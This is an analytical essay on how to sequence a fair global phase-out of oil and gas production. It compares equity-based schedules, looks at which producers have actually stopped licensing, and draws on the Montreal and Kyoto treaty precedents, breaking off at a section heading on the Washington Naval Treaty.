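| 3 | 9.9 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 28% | 2043 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 13.5 | 18% | 2045 |
| 5 (poorest) | 9.9 | 16.1 | 15.9 | 14% | 2050 |

The two sets of figures differ by at most about 0.2 years, roughly what one would expect from rounding the shares and weights to whole percentages. Calverley and Anderson's results also show a transfer of 29 billion tonnes, or 21%, in this case, slightly more than the 20% they describe.

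The transfer is smaller than the end dates suggest. Groups 1 and 2 keep 80% of their 65% share, so they still extract 52% of the remaining oil and gas. Group 5 produces for more than twice as many years as Group 1, but it gets about 38 billion tonnes while Group 1 keeps about 50 billion. The richest producers started with three times the output, and the method only partly corrects for that.

### From years of output to a closing date

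Group 1's budget would last 6.6 years at its starting rate of production, but it lasts twelve because output falls along the way. Calverley and Anderson fit an S-shaped curve to each group's budget, so output falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again at the end.

The curve is symmetrical, so a group's output halves after the number of years its budget would last at its starting rate of production. Group 1 reaches that point 6.6 years after January 2022, in the middle of 2028, and Group 5 in late 2037. Calverley and Anderson count production as finished when it falls to 5% of its 2018 level, because they assume a country would close its last few facilities together.

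The end date also depends on another choice, the steepness of the curve. They used the gentlest slope that fits each budget, down to a minimum that prevents small amounts of production from dragging on for decades. In the central case, they let Group 5's curve go below this minimum because civil society reviewers wanted the poorest producers to have a later date. The formula for the curve implies that Group 5 would otherwise have finished in about 2048, so the exception gives it about two more years but no more oil to sell.

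An end date therefore does little to limit a country's total production without a schedule of cuts leading up to it. A rich country that kept pumping at full rate until 2034 would meet its deadline but use nearly twice its budget.

### The choices behind the dates

The 20% transfer is the choice that matters most for fairness, and the formula does not determine it. The weights set the proportions in which groups give and receive, but not the total. Calverley and Anderson chose the amount through repeated discussion with their client and outside reviewers. They found that a smaller transfer made the poorer groups stop infeasibly early, and a larger one did the same to the richer groups. A reader who thinks the United States could close its wells faster than the 20% transfer requires would choose a higher figure, which would change every date in the table.

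The income measure has practical and conceptual problems. No consistent dataset existed for how much oil and gas contribute to each economy, so Calverley and Anderson searched the web country by country. They found or inferred figures for 60 countries and assumed 1% for the other 28, which together produce only 1.7% of the world's oil and gas. Some sources counted indirect income, and some included other kinds of mining.

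I worry more about using one number for two things than about the data. India gets about 2% of its GDP from oil and gas, while South Sudan gets 60%, but both are in Group 5 and have until 2050. On Muttitt and Kartha's reasoning, India could stop fairly soon if others helped to pay.

Qatar gets 40% of its GDP from oil and gas but has the same deadline as Canada, which gets 10%.

The group boundaries also create some odd results. Equatorial Guinea has $7,715 per person without oil and gas, just above the poverty line, so it must end production by 2045. India has $6,887 and gets five more years, although Equatorial Guinea depends on oil for 60% of its GDP. Calverley and Anderson accept that better data would allow a separate schedule for each country.

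They also say that a different measure would change which countries belong to each group but not the groups' budgets, which seems too strong. Russia produces almost 15% of the world's oil and gas, and its income excluding that production is only slightly above the average that divides givers from receivers. If Russia moved down to Group 3, the givers would hold about 50% of the budget instead of 65%. A 20% transfer would shrink from 28 billion tonnes to about 21 billion, and more producers would share it.

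The carbon budget is also uncertain. Thawing permafrost, forest fires and other feedbacks could shrink it by another 145 billion tonnes at the top of the IPCC's range, five times the amount that moves from rich producers to poor ones.

### Why smaller budgets leave less room for fairness

Calverley and Anderson apply the same method to a larger and a smaller budget. Under the larger one, which gives a 50% chance of staying within 1.7°C, the 20% transfer is 55 billion tonnes, and Group 1 stops in 2045 and Group 5 in 2062. Under the smaller one, which gives a 67% chance of 1.5°C, the transfer is only 20 billion tonnes, and the dates are 2031 and 2042. The poorest group gets about 2.4 times as many years of output as the richest in every case, but the difference falls from 17.4 years under the largest budget to 6.4 under the smallest.

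Rich producers could in principle make up for this by giving away a larger percentage. If Groups 1 and 2 had stopped all production on 1 January 2022, the other countries could have continued at their 2018 rate for about 28 years. But the world's oil and gas production would have immediately fallen by two thirds. Calverley and Anderson consider even a near-immediate stop by Group 1 alone practically and politically infeasible.

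They conclude that later deadlines alone can no longer make the phase-out fair, and call their own division of the budget the "least unfair" one available. Even Group 5 has to cut output by 14% by 2030. They therefore also want large financial transfers, but don't estimate how large.

### Stopping production without stopping use

The whole schedule assumes that a country that stops producing oil can still buy it. Calverley and Anderson argue that oil is cheap to ship by tanker, so a country's energy supply depends little on where the oil comes from. If American wells had to close early, American drivers could still buy petrol. Early closure would also help poorer exporters, because rich countries that had closed their wells would have to import whatever oil they still used.

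The premise is weaker for gas, which needs pipelines or expensive terminals. It mostly fails for coal, because countries tend to burn what they mine, which is why Calverley and Anderson plan for coal differently. Even oil, which can be bought on the world market, may be unaffordable for a poor country that closes its own wells, because the country loses export earnings and then needs foreign currency to pay for imports.

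The Civil Society Equity Review's *An Equitable Phaseout of Fossil Fuel Extraction* (2023) gives this problem more weight. The review is a joint project of campaign groups, development charities and trade unions. Its report counts a country's use of its own fuel as part of its dependence, because imports can be expensive and their prices can change sharply. Domestic coal supplies 69% of South Africa's primary energy, while domestic oil and gas supply 27% of Norway's.

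### A schedule based on dependence

The Civil Society Equity Review combines three measures with equal weight: the share of a country's energy that comes from its own fossil fuels, the share of government revenue that comes from extraction, and the share of the workforce employed in extraction. It then scales the result up for poorer countries, so a country with little income above a basic standard of living counts as more dependent than a rich country with the same figures.

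The review calculates this score separately for coal, oil and gas. It starts from an IPCC scenario with low energy demand, in which fossil fuel production falls by 58% between 2020 and 2030, and lets each country's production fall faster or slower than the world average according to its score. The United States, Canada, Australia and Britain have to end extraction of all three fuels by 2031. Norway has until 2030. Iraq has until 2050 for oil but until 2033 for gas, on which it depends much less.

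These deadlines for rich countries are about three years earlier than Calverley and Anderson's. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since the review counts a 90% fall from 2023 levels as the end of production, while Calverley and Anderson require a 95% fall from 2018 levels. The two schedules differ much more on India, because it is poor but gets little of its revenue or employment from oil. India's oil deadline is 2031 in the review and 2050 in Calverley and Anderson's schedule.

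An early end date is reasonable for a poor country only if it receives financial support. The Civil Society Equity Review estimates that poorer producers need at least "hundreds of billions of dollars per year". Countries with above-average capacity would pay in proportion to their wealth and past emissions. France and Japan would contribute even though they extract almost no fossil fuels, because they too grew rich by burning them.

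The estimate is very rough. The review used transition plans and studies from South Africa, Scotland, Spain and the European Union, and found costs of $23,000 to $225,000 per fossil fuel job per year. With 18.2 million extraction workers worldwide, that comes to $420 billion to $4.1 trillion a year. The review counts only part of the lower figure as support owed to poorer countries. Most of the examples involve slow or partial phase-outs in places with established welfare systems, so the cost of replacing Iraq's economy in 25 years could be much higher.

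The review also regards extraction as a harm that some countries need longer to stop, and rejects the idea that it is granting rights to extract. Iraq's 2050 deadline therefore reflects how long it would take to replace the revenue, and Iraq would have no claim to the full period if it could finish sooner.

### A ranking based on historical responsibility

Neither schedule uses a country's past extraction or emissions to set its deadline. In *Equitable fossil fuel phaseout*, Sengupta (2024) adds this test in a ranking of 35 countries for the Centre for Science and Environment, a research and campaign group in New Delhi. Her responsibility score is the mean of total fossil fuel production since 1965, average consumption per person, and average CO2 emissions per person, each scaled from 0 for the lowest country in the set to 1 for the highest. A separate capacity score combines income, human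 development, economic diversity and dependence on fossil fuel profits.

Her ranking has no end dates, but this table sets it beside the two schedules. A high responsibility score means that a country should lead, and a high capacity score means that it can do so more easily.

| Country | End date for oil and gas, Calverley and Anderson | End date for oil, Civil Society Equity Review | Responsibility score, Sengupta | Capacity score, Sengupta |
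|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2034 | 2031 | 0.600 | 0.86 |
| Norway | 2034 | 2030 | 0.141 | 0.70 |
| Qatar | 2034 | 2031 | 0.688 | 0.61 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2039 | 2041 | 0.320 | 0.47 |
| China | 2043 | 2031 | 0.294 | 0.67 |
| Nigeria | 2050 | 2039 | 0.044 | 0.26 |
| India | 2050 | 2031 | 0.053 | 0.42 |
| Iraq | 2050 | 2050 | 0.066 | 0.16 |

All three methods put the United States near the front and Iraq at or near the back. They disagree most about China and India, and about rich countries with modest past emissions. Norway, for example, has the earliest oil deadline in the Equity Review but ranks only fifteenth on Sengupta's responsibility score, behind Kazakhstan. It ranks that low because it gets most of its electricity from hydropower and has burned relatively little of its own oil.

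That result shows why Sengupta's score is hard to apply to producers. Two of its three parts measure consumption or emissions, so it partly ranks countries by how much fuel they burned. Japan and South Africa both score 0.116, although Japan extracts almost nothing. Sengupta acknowledges that she doesn't separate the responsibility of producers from that of consumers.

Her capacity score also doesn't show which countries would need money from abroad. Kuwait and Bangladesh both get 0.37, Kuwait because its rich economy depends so heavily on oil and Bangladesh because it is poor, but only Bangladesh would need that money.

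### Whether poor countries would gain from a larger share

The main quantitative objection to sequencing comes from Pye, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *An equitable redistribution of unburnable carbon*. They used a model of the world's energy system that normally finds the cheapest way to meet a climate target. To shift production towards poorer countries, they added a carbon tax on extraction that was highest for countries with very high human development, lower for those with high development, and zero for the rest. They intended the tax as a way to explore the question, not as a policy proposal.

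Shifting gas production to poorer regions took very high taxes and a long time. With warming limited to 1.75°C, these regions produced about as much gas in 2040 as in the cheapest scenario, and gained a significantly larger share only after that. That gain required taxes of $188 to $375 per tonne of CO2 on producers such as Russia and the Middle East from 2050. A tax of that size on oil would be roughly $80 to $160 a barrel. Poorer regions gained a larger share of the oil market by 2040, but mainly because everyone else's production had fallen. Their own output was about the same as in 2020.

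The market was also shrinking in the modelled scenario. World oil and gas production had fallen by around 60% by 2060, and much of what remained depended on power stations that burn wood or other plant matter and bury the CO2. Pye and colleagues doubt that a new producer could do well by entering such a market late, especially since foreign oil companies usually recover their costs before the host government earns much.

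Redistribution also made the whole system more expensive, because it replaced cheap fuel with fuel that cost more to extract and needed new infrastructure. Some of the extra cost fell on poor countries that import their energy. When Pye and colleagues based the tax on past benefit instead of human development, energy costs rose even in the group that gained production, because it used much of the expensive fuel itself. They conclude that the economic case for redistribution is weak, although they still want rich countries to lead the phase-out and end their production subsidies.

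These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants Tanzania or Namibia to build a new gas industry while Norway closes its own. Sengupta reports that Ghana, speaking for African negotiators in 2024, argued for a similar arrangement in which developed countries would stop producing and developing countries would fill the gap.

They have much less bearing on the schedules described here, which allow no new fields but let poorer countries close existing ones more slowly. In Calverley and Anderson's schedule, even Group 5 cuts output from the start, and the Equity Review rules out new fields and mines everywhere. Iraq, for example, already has its wells, pipelines and export terminals. Letting it use them longer avoids much of the new investment that makes redistribution slow and expensive in the model, and the benefit comes in the 2020s and 2030s instead of after 2040.

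The reply has limits. Oil fields lose output every year unless companies keep spending on them, so holding Group 5's decline to 14% over eight years would probably require continued drilling in existing fields. The concern about importers also remains. If cheap wells in rich countries close while more expensive ones elsewhere stay open, the same amount of oil costs more to supply, and countries such as Bangladesh that import much of their fuel may pay some of the extra cost. Slower closure does little for poor countries that produce no oil.

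### How much of the 2022 budget is gone

Calverley and Anderson's carbon budget of 361 billion tonnes would have lasted 9.8 years from January 2022 at the emissions rate of the time. Almost five years have passed, so steady emissions would have used about half of it. The share actually used is probably a little higher, because projected fossil emissions for 2026 are above the 36.7 billion tonnes they assumed for 2021.

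The delay shortens the richest producers' timetable the most. If Group 1's output has stayed at its 2018 level, it has used 4.9 of its 6.6 years of production at that level. With 1.7 years left, a steady decline starting now would have to reach zero during 2030 instead of 2034. Group 5 would still have about eleven years of production, because its schedule required only a slow decline at first. If Group 1 takes longer, either the world exceeds the budget or poorer producers lose some of the time the transfer was supposed to give them.

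The world will probably exceed 1.5°C. Grant, Waterton and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Highest possible ambition* that very fast cuts could still bring temperatures back below that level before 2100. Their pathways cover demand for fossil fuels but not which producers should supply it. Calverley and Anderson's 1.7°C case, with end dates from 2045 to 2062, is less out of date. Its budget equalled 18.3 years of emissions in January 2022. If emissions had stayed constant since then, a little over 13 years' worth would remain.

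## Whether fossil fuel producers have followed the order

If the richest producers had followed Calverley and Anderson's curve since 2022, their oil and gas output would now be about 30% below its 2018 level. The United States, by far the largest of them, has increased output more than any other country. The rich countries that have stopped issuing licences mostly produce very little. Among poorer producers, Colombia acted early, but its new government is now undoing the policy.

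### Who has stopped licensing

The table shows the best-known halts, with rough shares for oil and gas combined in 2024. The last column gives the end date under Calverley and Anderson's central case. Colombia's date is inferred from its income.

| Producer | What it did | Share of world output | End date on the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Cancelled new licensing rounds in 2020; extraction ends in 2050 | Under 0.1% | 2034 |
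| France | Banned new exploration in 2017; extraction ends in 2040 | About 0.01% | 2034 |
| United Kingdom | Decided in 2025 to license no new fields; no end date | About 0.7% | 2034 |
| Colombia | Stopped awarding exploration contracts after 2022; now reversing | About 0.6% | 2040s |

Denmark, France and Britain moved before most other producers, which fits the order because all three are rich. But France would finish six years later than the schedule allows, and Denmark sixteen years later, on the same date the schedule sets for Iraq. Britain's policy also lets companies drill next to existing fields.

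These countries gave up little. The Danish government estimated that its decision would cost about 13 billion kroner ($2 billion) over decades. France extracts about 1% of the oil it burns. Spain has a law ending extraction in 2042 but extracts very little. New Zealand stopped granting offshore exploration permits in 2018, and a later government repealed the ban in 2025.

### The United States, Canada, Australia and Norway

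These four countries increased their combined oil and gas production by nearly 40% between 2015 and 2024, while production in the rest of the world fell by 2%, according to Oil Change International's *Planet Wreckers* (2025). Their share of world output rose from a quarter to nearly a third. The United States alone added almost 11 million barrels of oil equivalent a day (a unit that counts gas by its energy content), which was over 90% of the net global increase.

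Oil Change International campaigns for rich countries to phase out "first and fastest", and contrasts the four with poorer producers that held output steady or cut it. The contrast is real, but the 2% fall is not a sign that producers were following a fair order, because Venezuela's oil industry collapsed during this period and OPEC and its partners held back output to support the price.

Government plans show a slightly different pattern. According to the Production Gap Report's *2025 Report* (2025), governments plan to produce 31% more oil, 92% more gas and 500% more coal in 2030 than a 1.5°C pathway allows. IISD's *Governments’ Fossil Fuel Production Plans Continue to Steer World Further From Paris* (2025) reports that 17 of the 20 large producers studied plan to extract more of at least one fuel by 2030. Only Norway, Britain and Australia plan to produce less oil and gas by then, according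 to NationofChange's *Report warns governments plan double fossil fuel extraction allowed under 1.5°C* (2025).

| Country | Output from 2015 to 2024 | Plans and recent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Largest increase of any country | Awarded 74 exploration licences in April 2026 alone |
| Canada | Third-largest increase among the 15 biggest producers | No planned cut in oil and gas by 2030 |
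| Australia | Up 77%, with gas output doubling | Plans a cut by 2030, but has extended a very large gas project |
| Norway | Increased | Expects a decline towards 2030, but still licenses Arctic drilling |

The expected decline in Norway's oil and gas output has little to do with climate policy. Reuters' *Norway’s Oil and Gas Output Will Fall Towards 2030, Regulator Says* (2026) attributes it to smaller developments replacing large ones that are ending. Down To Earth's *Global North fuels climate crisis* (2025) points out that Norway continues to offer new areas in the Arctic. Even a country that drills whatever it can find will eventually produce less, so a falling forecast is weak evidence that a government has decided to stop.

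Oil Change International's *New data exposes Global North countries* estimates that the four countries would keep 32 billion tonnes of CO2 in the ground by halting their planned new oil and gas extraction. That is more than Calverley and Anderson's entire transfer from rich producers to poorer ones, which was about 28 billion tonnes. If the four stopped alone, extra production elsewhere would offset some of the 32 billion, but the comparison still suggests that new fields in rich countries could use up everything the transfer was meant to free.

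The four are responsible for only part of the gap, though. Coal has by far the largest excess, and most of the world's coal comes from China, India and Indonesia. Even if the United States and the other three closed every oil well on schedule, planned coal production would still be far above what a 1.5°C limit allows.

### Colombia moved early and turned back

Colombia is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a poorer producer moves ahead of its turn. President Gustavo Petro, who took office in 2022, stopped awarding new oil and gas exploration contracts but let existing fields keep running. Muttitt and Winkler recommend roughly this for every country, rich or poor, so the step was modest by the standards of the phase-out literature. It was still considerable for Colombia, because the state oil company, Ecopetrol, is among the largest sources of government revenue and export earnings,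 and no group of rich countries had agreed to replace that income.

Petro's successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office on 7 August 2026 and promised in his inaugural speech to expand exploration and authorise fracking. ABC News' *Colombia's new president signals energy policy shift, backs oil and gas* (2026) reports that he called energy security a matter of national sovereignty and cited falling reserves, rising electricity demand and an approaching drought that could cut hydropower. In September he announced that Colombia was "fully" reopening exploration and the signing of new contracts.

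MercoPress' *De la Espriella announces the reopening of oil exploration in Colombia* (2026) notes that the announcement does not itself change the existing legal framework, and that fracking would require the government to reverse the cancellation of pilot projects and overcome regulatory and judicial restrictions. *Colombia Plans a US$10B Oil and Gas Restart* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the country's oil agency estimates reviving drilling will cost about $10 billion and expects the turning point in the first quarter of 2027. As of late 2026, the halt is over as a policy, but most of the new wells have not been drilled.

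Foreign investment in Colombia's mining and oil industries fell by 34% between 2023 and 2025, to about $6.9 billion, according to La República's *Industrias petrolera y minera se muestran optimistas con el nuevo gobierno* (2026). Petro's halt probably caused some of the drop, but his government also raised taxes on oil and coal companies, oil prices fell over the same years, and the figure covers mining as well as oil.

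The shortage of reserves is even harder to blame on the halt. New licences take so long to yield oil that the contracts Petro refused to sign in 2023 would have added very little to supply in 2026. The shortage is mostly due to a lack of discoveries in the 2010s. But voters had no particular reason to work this out, and they tend to blame a government that refuses licences while reserves are falling.

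### What producers were paid to stop

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries paid $3.6 billion over thirteen years, half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. The government calculated that this would avoid about 407 million tonnes of CO2, which works out at roughly $9 a tonne. That would have been a cheap way to cut emissions, provided the oil stayed in the ground and other producers did not pump more to replace it.

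By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.4% of the sum sought, and Correa cancelled the offer. Germany had been among the most interested donors, but its development minister declined to pay into the fund, partly because he feared setting a precedent for other oil owners. Donors also had to consider that a later Ecuadorian president might allow drilling. Ecuador promised them certificates that would entitle them to a refund if it drilled, but a refund would not reverse the emissions.

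The field began producing oil in 2016. In August 2023, about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to shut it down, with no international payment on offer. The government closed the first of nearly 250 wells a year later and said closing the rest would take until the end of the decade. Ecuador may therefore leave much of the oil in the ground for domestic reasons, after failing to persuade foreign donors to pay for the same decision.

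The coal transition partnerships, in which rich countries promise finance to coal-dependent ones, began with much larger sums. Donors pledged $8.5 billion to South Africa in 2021, then $20 billion to Indonesia and $15.5 billion to Vietnam in 2022. These deals mainly cover power stations, so they affect mines indirectly, by removing their customers.

Payments have been slow. South Africa's first large sum was €600 million in loans from France and Germany in late 2022. By early 2025 Indonesian officials could cite only about $1 billion in approved funding, some of which had yet to arrive. These sums are far below the headline pledges, though they do not give a single disbursement rate because donors and recipients count loans, guarantees and approvals differently. The United States withdrew from all three partnerships in March 2025.

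It also matters whether the money comes as grants or loans. Grants made up only about 4% of South Africa's original package, and the rest was loans and guarantees. A cheap loan can finance a wind farm that earns revenue. It is much less useful for retraining miners or supporting a town that has lost its main employer, because neither produces income to repay it. South Africa has since postponed the closure of several old coal stations to 2030.

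Climate finance is also small compared with the estimated need. Oil Change International estimates that rich countries have provided $280 billion since the Paris Agreement, after discounting loans, or around $30 billion a year for all climate purposes. The Civil Society Equity Review estimates that a fair phase-out alone needs hundreds of billions a year. Poor fossil fuel producers have had to rely on separate deals that a donor can leave, without a standing fund like the one the Montreal Protocol had for phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals.

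### Santa Marta left the order open

In April 2026 Colombia and the Netherlands hosted a conference in Santa Marta devoted to moving away from fossil fuels. The hosts invited the participants, so they could leave out the states that usually block the subject at UN talks. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *High-level Segment of the First Conference on Transitioning Away from Fossil Fuels* (2026) reports that the 57 countries at the ministerial part accounted for about a third of world fossil fuel consumption but only a fifth of production. Any order of halting agreed there would therefore have left out the countries responsible for most production.

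The participants did not agree on one. They set up a scientific panel, a second conference in Tuvalu, and workstreams on national roadmaps, on economic dependence and finance, and on trade. France described its own end dates and asked others to draw up roadmaps too. Nigeria wanted a phase-down instead of a phase-out, to give exporting countries time. In the Bulletin's summary of the opening session, Norway, Canada and Australia talked about clean energy, energy security and cooperation, but not about when they would end their own extraction.

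The countries also disagreed about whether to negotiate. Panama and Malawi wanted a new legal instrument, while Italy stressed that there was nothing to negotiate. Without an agreement, each government writes its own roadmap and chooses its own end date, so Canada has no obligation to finish before Nigeria.

### Two accounts of Antalya

At the UN climate summit in Antalya in November, the hosts, Turkey and Australia, proposed a main text called the Antalya Pact. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, describes a draft that reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and set an ambition for electricity to supply 35% of final energy by 2035, but did not explicitly call for a transition away from fossil fuels.

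Carbon Brief reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected this text in the final hours. It says the pact had no clear language on fossil fuels or climate finance, and that many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on money, including indecision over a $120 billion target for adapting to climate change.

Third World Network, a research and advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries in these talks, blames the EU. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, write that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text referred to the transition away from fossil fuels. They say many developing countries had already accepted a text that leaned towards the EU's priorities, and were willing to adopt the pact despite its poor terms on finance. Their account of the private meetings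 relies on unnamed sources, so it is hard to check.

They also dispute the EU's claim that 130 countries supported its demand, and an academic who watched the closing session supports them. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) explains that about 130 countries had backed a letter, but far fewer objected to the pact. The objectors included the EU, Panama, Vanuatu, the Marshall Islands and Norway. Norway helped to reject the text for saying too little about fossil fuels in the same year that its own output held steady.

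In a third version, the oil exporters were to blame. Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a group led by Saudi Arabia and including Russia blocked any mention of fossil fuels. This is compatible with the other two versions because UN climate decisions need consensus, so the exporters could keep the wording out and the EU could then refuse a text without it. Whether one blames the exporters or the EU depends on what one thinks a reasonable text would have contained.

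The dispute matters for sequencing because the disputed wording did not say who would stop first. A general call to leave fossil fuels, without dates or money attached, applies equally to Nigeria and Norway. According to the COP Observatory, the African Group objected that the pact promised to triple adaptation finance without a baseline or a figure, but did not try to block it. Rich countries were asking for a firmer commitment on production than they were willing to make on finance, which is nearly the opposite of what the fair phase-out proposals recommend.

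Several critics accused the EU of hypocrisy. Das (2026), in *It's a shame*, notes that the EU's climate commissioner walked out as the Saudi delegation began to speak, although the EU had bought $15.6 billion of Saudi crude in 2025. This criticism is partly mistaken, because under the fair schedules rich countries would import oil from more dependent exporters. A developing-country negotiator quoted by Chatterjee and Kung made the stronger criticism that Europe has turned to Africa for gas while calling for a phase-out. Those purchases conflict with the schedules if they lead to new gas fields.

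### Cost, domestic politics and distrust

Cost only partly explains why producers have not followed the order. It explains the poor producers fairly well. Colombia would have had to replace its oil revenue without outside help, and Ecuador resumed its plans to drill when nobody paid it not to. Cost also explains why France could move early. But if cost to the whole economy decided the matter, the United States and Canada, whose public budgets hardly depend on oil and gas, would have moved long before Colombia did.

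Domestic politics better explains the rich producers' behaviour. Closing American wells would cost the country little but would cost oil companies, their workers and some states a great deal, and those groups have much more reason to organise than the people who would benefit. Politics also explains the timing of reversals, since New Zealand and Colombia both dropped their halts after a change of government. In Ecuador, domestic politics led to a closure instead, when voters chose to close a field that their governments had wanted to exploit.

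Producers like to blame their expansion on distrust of one another, because this makes them sound reluctant to expand. If one country cuts production, others will sell part of the missing oil, so its government may reasonably wait until they are bound too. But if distrust were the main obstacle, a government could promise at little risk to stop if others did. Canada, for example, could offer to end extraction in 2034 provided the United States and Australia did the same. None of the four large Western producers has made such an offer. They act more like countries that want to keep producing than countries waiting for others to commit.

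Distrust seems to matter more between rich and poor countries. Donors doubted that Ecuador would keep its oil in the ground, and Indonesia has good reason to doubt donors after the American withdrawal. A treaty with a dependable fund could reduce this distrust. It would help much less in Texas or Alberta, where the people who would lose their jobs are citizens of rich countries whose governments could afford to compensate them now.

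## Earlier treaties that gave latecomers more time or fixed a ranking

No treaty has yet offered Nigeria a later closing date than Norway, so there is no direct evidence of how poorer producers would respond to such an offer. But states have accepted and refused unequal limits on other things, and people who design limits for AI often borrow from those treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 let poorer states make cuts later than rich ones. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 fixed a ranking. The first allowed some states more battleships than others, and the second allowed only some states to have nuclear weapons.

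In the table, latecomers are the states that were behind in whatever the treaty limited.

| Treaty | What latecomers received | What they gave up | Substitutes | When the unequal treatment was meant to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | Ten extra years and, from 1990, money and technology | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Available, but mostly from Western firms | When both groups reached zero |
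| Kyoto | No targets, and income from emissions credits | Nothing binding | Expensive at the time | No date |
| Washington | A halt to American battleship building and to new bases in the western Pacific | The 70% of American strength that Japan's navy wanted | Cruisers and submarines | After 1936, if any party gave notice |
| NPT | Peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament | Nuclear weapons | Alliances, for some | After disarmament, with no date |

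### Montreal: ten more years and a fund

In the 1980s, factories used CFCs to cool refrigerators, make foam and clean circuit boards. These chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and rich countries used most of them. According to UNEP's *Article 5*, the 1987 Montreal Protocol let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person each year. Its consumption could rise in the meantime, but not above that limit. Its cuts would then be measured from its average consumption in 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kg per person if that was lower.

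This limit left a lot of room to grow. *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, from the Indian organisation Development Alternatives, reports that India was still producing less than 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year a decade later. India had nearly a billion people by then, so the limit would have allowed it to consume almost 300,000 tonnes. The starting point for its cuts was less generous because it was based on India's actual use. In effect, this was grandfathering with a late reference period, so a country that expanded its use before 1997 had a higher level to cut from.

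China and India stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol anyway. They had done little of the damage to the ozone layer, and hundreds of millions of their households did not yet own a refrigerator. Western companies controlled the substitutes for CFCs. The protocol committed its parties to "facilitate" subsidies and access to technology, but it specified no amount of money and created no institution to provide it.

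Both countries were large enough to ruin the agreement. At 0.3 kg per person a year, their combined two billion people would have consumed about 600,000 tonnes annually, more than half of world production in the mid-1980s. Mexico lacked that power and ratified in 1988 without a fund.

The parties created the fund in London in June 1990. GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* notes that neither China nor India signed the protocol until then. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Pfluger's *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010) examines why the two countries ratified, and credits the protocol's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the rules on technology transfer.

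The London meeting also amended UNEP's *Article 5* to say that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation". If the money or technology does not arrive, a country can notify the other parties that it is unable to comply. They must then consider its case at their next meeting, and they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they do. Indonesia had no such protection under the coal transition partnerships when the United States withdrew.

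The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out by barring its members from trading the controlled chemicals with them. Those countries risked losing both suppliers and export markets. Supporters of sequencing tend to mention the fund more often than the trade ban, but it is hard to know which did more to persuade India to join.

India did not get all the money it wanted. The Hindu reports that India sought $1 billion for the fund and that Western governments offered $240 million for 1991 to 1993, with more to follow. Development Alternatives puts the net cost of India's phase-out at about $1.6 billion, of which the fund had approved some $24 million after four years. Those were early years, though, and a country applying for grants has little reason to underestimate its costs. According to India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money*, one Indian business group found that foreign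 manufacturers would share their technology only in return for majority stakes in Indian companies.

The bargain worked despite these complaints. Dialogue Earth reports that every country is now a full party and that Chinese enterprises have received more than $1 billion from the fund. Developing countries had to end almost all use of CFCs by 2010. According to UN scientific assessments, the ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 state around 2040. Atmospheric measurements showed that somebody was still making one of the banned CFCs after 2012, much of it in eastern China, but emissions fell again once Chinese authorities acted.

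Poorer countries also agreed to staggered limits on the chemicals that replaced CFCs. They froze their use of one group, HCFCs, in 2013 and must end it by 2030, apart from small amounts for uses such as servicing old equipment. Some developing countries have until 2047 to make their last cut in HFCs, which warm the climate.

The substitutes did the same job, which helped a great deal. An Indian family does not care which chemical cools its refrigerator, as long as the refrigerator does not cost much more. The industry was also small enough for rich countries to pay a good part of the cost, which would be much harder for oil.

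### Kyoto: no date for the exempt states

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Union, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets and could earn money by hosting projects that cut emissions, such as wind farms, and selling the resulting credits to rich countries. They had almost nothing to lose by joining, so their participation is weak evidence of what latecomers will tolerate.

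The United States, the richest country, refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 that the government should not sign any agreement that set new limits for rich countries without also setting scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. But governments had already agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the protocol would contain no new commitments for developing countries, so no text could satisfy both the Senate resolution and the Berlin agreement. Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

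China's emissions from fossil fuels nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012, passing those of the United States around 2006. By 2012 the exempt states together emitted more than the states with targets, and world fossil emissions were more than 50% above their 1990 level. The states that remained bound by their targets met them, though partly by buying credits and partly because Soviet industry had collapsed after 1990. Canada withdrew, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, which covered only about 15% of world emissions. In 2015 governments gave up on binding targets and adopted the Paris Agreement.

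Kyoto and Montreal both required rich countries to move first, but only Montreal set a date for the others to follow. A developing country's extra time under Montreal depended partly on a measurable threshold and ran out after ten years. An American senator could therefore tell voters when China would have to stop making CFCs, but not when it would have to cut its carbon dioxide. Kyoto also relied on a 1992 list of industrialised countries, so South Korea, Singapore and Qatar, which were not on it, remained exempt however rich they became.

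A deadline for the exempted countries might not have saved Kyoto. Senators who opposed any climate treaty could vote for the resolution because of its clause on economic harm. Kyoto also meant burning less fossil fuel, which supplied about four fifths of the world's energy. Still, the comparison supports giving even the poorest producers an end date, as Calverley and Anderson's schedule does, rather than exempting them.

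### Why Japan accepted a smaller navy

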